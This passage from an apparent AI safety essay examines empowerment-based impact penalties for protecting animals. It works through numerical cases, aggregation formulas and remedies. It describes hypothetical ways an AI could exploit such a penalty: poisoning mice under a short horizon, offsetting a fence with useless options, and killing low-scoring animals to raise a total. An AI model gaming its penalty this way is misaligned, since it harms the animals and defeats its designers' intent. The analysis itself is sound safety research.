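Suppose an AI has to keep eight mice out of the half of a house that contains the kitchen. It can seal the gap they use, which halves their range and incurs a penalty of 1 bit per mouse, or 8 bits in all. Or it can dust the floors with an unavoidable poison that kills the mice after two days. With a horizon of one minute, the poison incurs no penalty, so the AI prefers it. If the horizon is three days, the penalty for poisoning is 13.93 bits per mouse, or about 111 bits in all, so the AI seals the gap.

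Harm from poisoned bait is harder to detect with this penalty. Empowerment measures what a mouse could do, and a mouse could leave the bait alone, so even a score computed over three days might barely fall. The score reflects the loss only if the AI first simulates what mice actually do with the bait and then computes empowerment for all of them, including those that died.

Gaps in the sensor model and the list of actions can also leave harm unpenalized. If the model of an elephant leaves out hearing, the AI isn't penalized for running a machine whose hum drowns out the rumbles of distant elephants. If the model of a mouse comes from recordings in a bare cage and doesn't include burrowing, the AI isn't penalized for paving over the soil.

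These errors are worse in a penalty than in a description, because the AI searches for plans that incur little penalty. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), quoted by Turner and colleagues, warns that an AI whose objective covers only part of its environment may cause major disruption elsewhere for even a tiny advantage. A penalty that counts only some harms could make this worse by steering the AI towards the others.

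### How scores become weights between species

If every *wᵢ* is 1, the penalty weights a bit equally in every animal. In the simple model, the penalty is 39.22 bits for killing a honeybee and 25.10 for killing an elephant, so under this penalty the AI should run over the elephant to save the bee. This ranking comes from the width of the patches in the model, not from a decision that bees matter more.

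The number of animals can affect the penalty even more than each animal's score. If a rotting apple contains 10,000 worms at 11.29 bits each, destroying it adds 112,900 bits to the penalty. Halving the ranges of 100,000 elephants would add less. Because the penalty ignores gains, random errors in the estimates also add up instead of canceling out. If the error in each worm's change follows a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 bits, the AI will register an average loss of 0.04 bits per worm when nothing has happened, or 400 bits for the apple.

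Heitzig and Potham propose a different way of combining scores for humans. If person *h* has power *I_h*, in bits, their total is

$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}.$$

A higher ξ gives more protection to whoever has least power. The axioms require only that ξ be greater than zero, so a value of 1 is allowed. The formula was developed for people and for a different measure of power, so applying it to animals' empowerment is an inference, not part of the original proposal.

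The weight of a small change in one individual's score is proportional to 2^(−ξ*I*). With ξ = 1, an animal modelled at 3 bits has 2¹⁷, or 131,072, times the weight of one modelled at 20 bits. With ξ = 0.1, the ratio is 3.2. This formula can let the lowest-scoring animal dominate, whereas a plain sum favours the most numerous animals.

Modelling choices determine how much each species counts. When all end states are certain and ξ = 1, an animal's weight is inversely proportional to the number of end states it can distinguish. In the simple model, a worm has 14,400 times the weight of an elephant. If the worm's patches are a tenth as wide, the ratio falls to 144. With a one-minute horizon and the original patches, the elephant scores lower than the worm, so it has 1.4 times the worm's weight.

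Deaths create a further problem. If one animal has 3 bits of empowerment and another has 20, the total is about 3 bits. If the first animal dies and drops out of the sum, the total rises to 20, so an AI maximising it would have an incentive to kill the animal with fewer options. If the dead animal stays in the sum at zero bits, the total falls to about zero, and whatever happens to the survivor barely changes it. Heitzig and Potham expect questions about population ethics to arise when their approach is applied on a very large scale, but with worms that live for 18 days, they arise almost immediately. A penalty would at least have to compare the same set of animals with and without the AI's action, counting those it kills as zero.

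### Empowerment and goals

Even for one animal, a loss in bits may not reflect what the animal needs. The fence around the only water, for example, reduced the animal's empowerment by just 0.00007 bits. Heitzig and Potham object to this lack of connection between empowerment and goals.

Oberman (2026) raises a related problem in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, a study of people who rely on AI advice. He wants a measure of power whose values can be subtracted to give the gap between what a person could originally have attained and what they actually attain, and he says empowerment doesn't meet this condition.

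In Heitzig and Potham's goal-based measure, *C_g* is the chance that a person attains goal *g*, reduced if it takes a long time, and power is

$$I=\log_2\sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta},$$

with ζ above 1, so that a reliable option counts for more than several unlikely ones. They suggest ζ = 2. Applied to an elephant with five goals (water, food, shade, other elephants and being anywhere else), all of which it can attain for certain and without delay, the measure gives log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. Losing the water lowers this by 0.32 bits, which is far more than 0.00007.

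The larger loss comes entirely from the list of goals. If the modeller divides food into grass, bark and fruit, the loss from removing the water is 0.22 bits instead. Heitzig and Potham recognise that splitting goals this way can distort the result. They suggest making every state a possible goal as one way to avoid choosing a list, but the waterhole is then one state among thousands again.

A defender of empowerment can reply that the two measures are related in some cases. Heitzig and Potham prove that their measure is never lower than empowerment in a one-step world where every outcome is a goal, ζ is 1 and the person acts perfectly rationally. Under those conditions, high empowerment guarantees some ability to attain goals. The guarantee fails for people who make mistakes, and animals surely make them too.

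Another reply is that a penalty doesn't need as good a measure as maximisation does. The AI only has to avoid taking options away, so it has less reason to give animals many useless ones. This is a fair point, but useless options can still hide a loss. Suppose an AI fences off half of an elephant's range and leaves behind a log that the elephant can roll into either of two positions, wherever the elephant ends up. The fence removes 1 bit, the log adds 1 bit, and the penalty is zero. To avoid this, the modeller could compute the loss using only the places and objects that existed before the AI acted, and leave out anything the AI added.

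### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to compare each animal only with itself and not add losses across animals. The AI could follow a rule that no animal may lose more than a tenth of its baseline score. Death is then a 100 percent loss for both a worm and an elephant, whatever the width of the patches, though smaller losses still depend on that width. However, a strict limit prevents the AI from making trade-offs. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a strict ban on irreversible change would stop a robot from making an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. Similarly, a strict limit on losses would stop a farm robot from digging up a field if doing so would harm a single worm beyond the limit.

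Using several horizons is easier to defend than using one. If the penalty uses the largest loss at 4, 10 and 100 steps, the fence incurs a penalty of 0.88 bits, and the AI can't avoid it just because the loss doesn't appear at a short horizon. But this also penalizes harmless changes, such as a wall with a distant gap that reduces the five-step score and leaves the 100-step score unchanged. The longest horizons matter most for slow harms, but empowerment at those horizons is also the hardest to estimate for real animals.

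The AI could also act only on conclusions that hold across all plausible models. Oberman's work suggests where to look for them. He ranks one situation above another if it allows every future the other allows, and notes that every measure of power that rises with the set of possible futures must agree with that ranking. When the walker can stand still, it can reach every cell without the fence that it can reach with it, so no choice of horizon or sensor can make the fence increase the walker's empowerment. The ranking doesn't cover a fence that comes with a new waterhole, because each situation then allows something the other doesn't. It also can't be used to choose between harming a bee and harming an elephant. The AI would need a default for those cases, such as doing nothing or asking a person, and might have to use it often.

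Tuning the penalty's strength, λ, would not change the relative weights of different species, because λ multiplies every animal's loss equally. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation to other scoring functions and adjusts λ during use, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Those scores could in principle include animals' empowerment, but someone would still have to decide which outcomes are undesirable.

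Adding a list of biological needs seems the most useful remedy for the harms we already know about. The AI could check directly whether an elephant can still reach water, food, shade and other elephants, and whether it is likely to be alive and healthy in a year. This would catch the fenced waterhole and the slow poison without relying on a tiny change in empowerment. Heitzig and Potham note that listing fundamental capabilities is difficult even for people, and a list for *C. elegans* or the honeybee would probably leave out something important. Empowerment could still be a second check for losses nobody thought to list, provided the AI can't offset an unmet need with a gain in empowerment.
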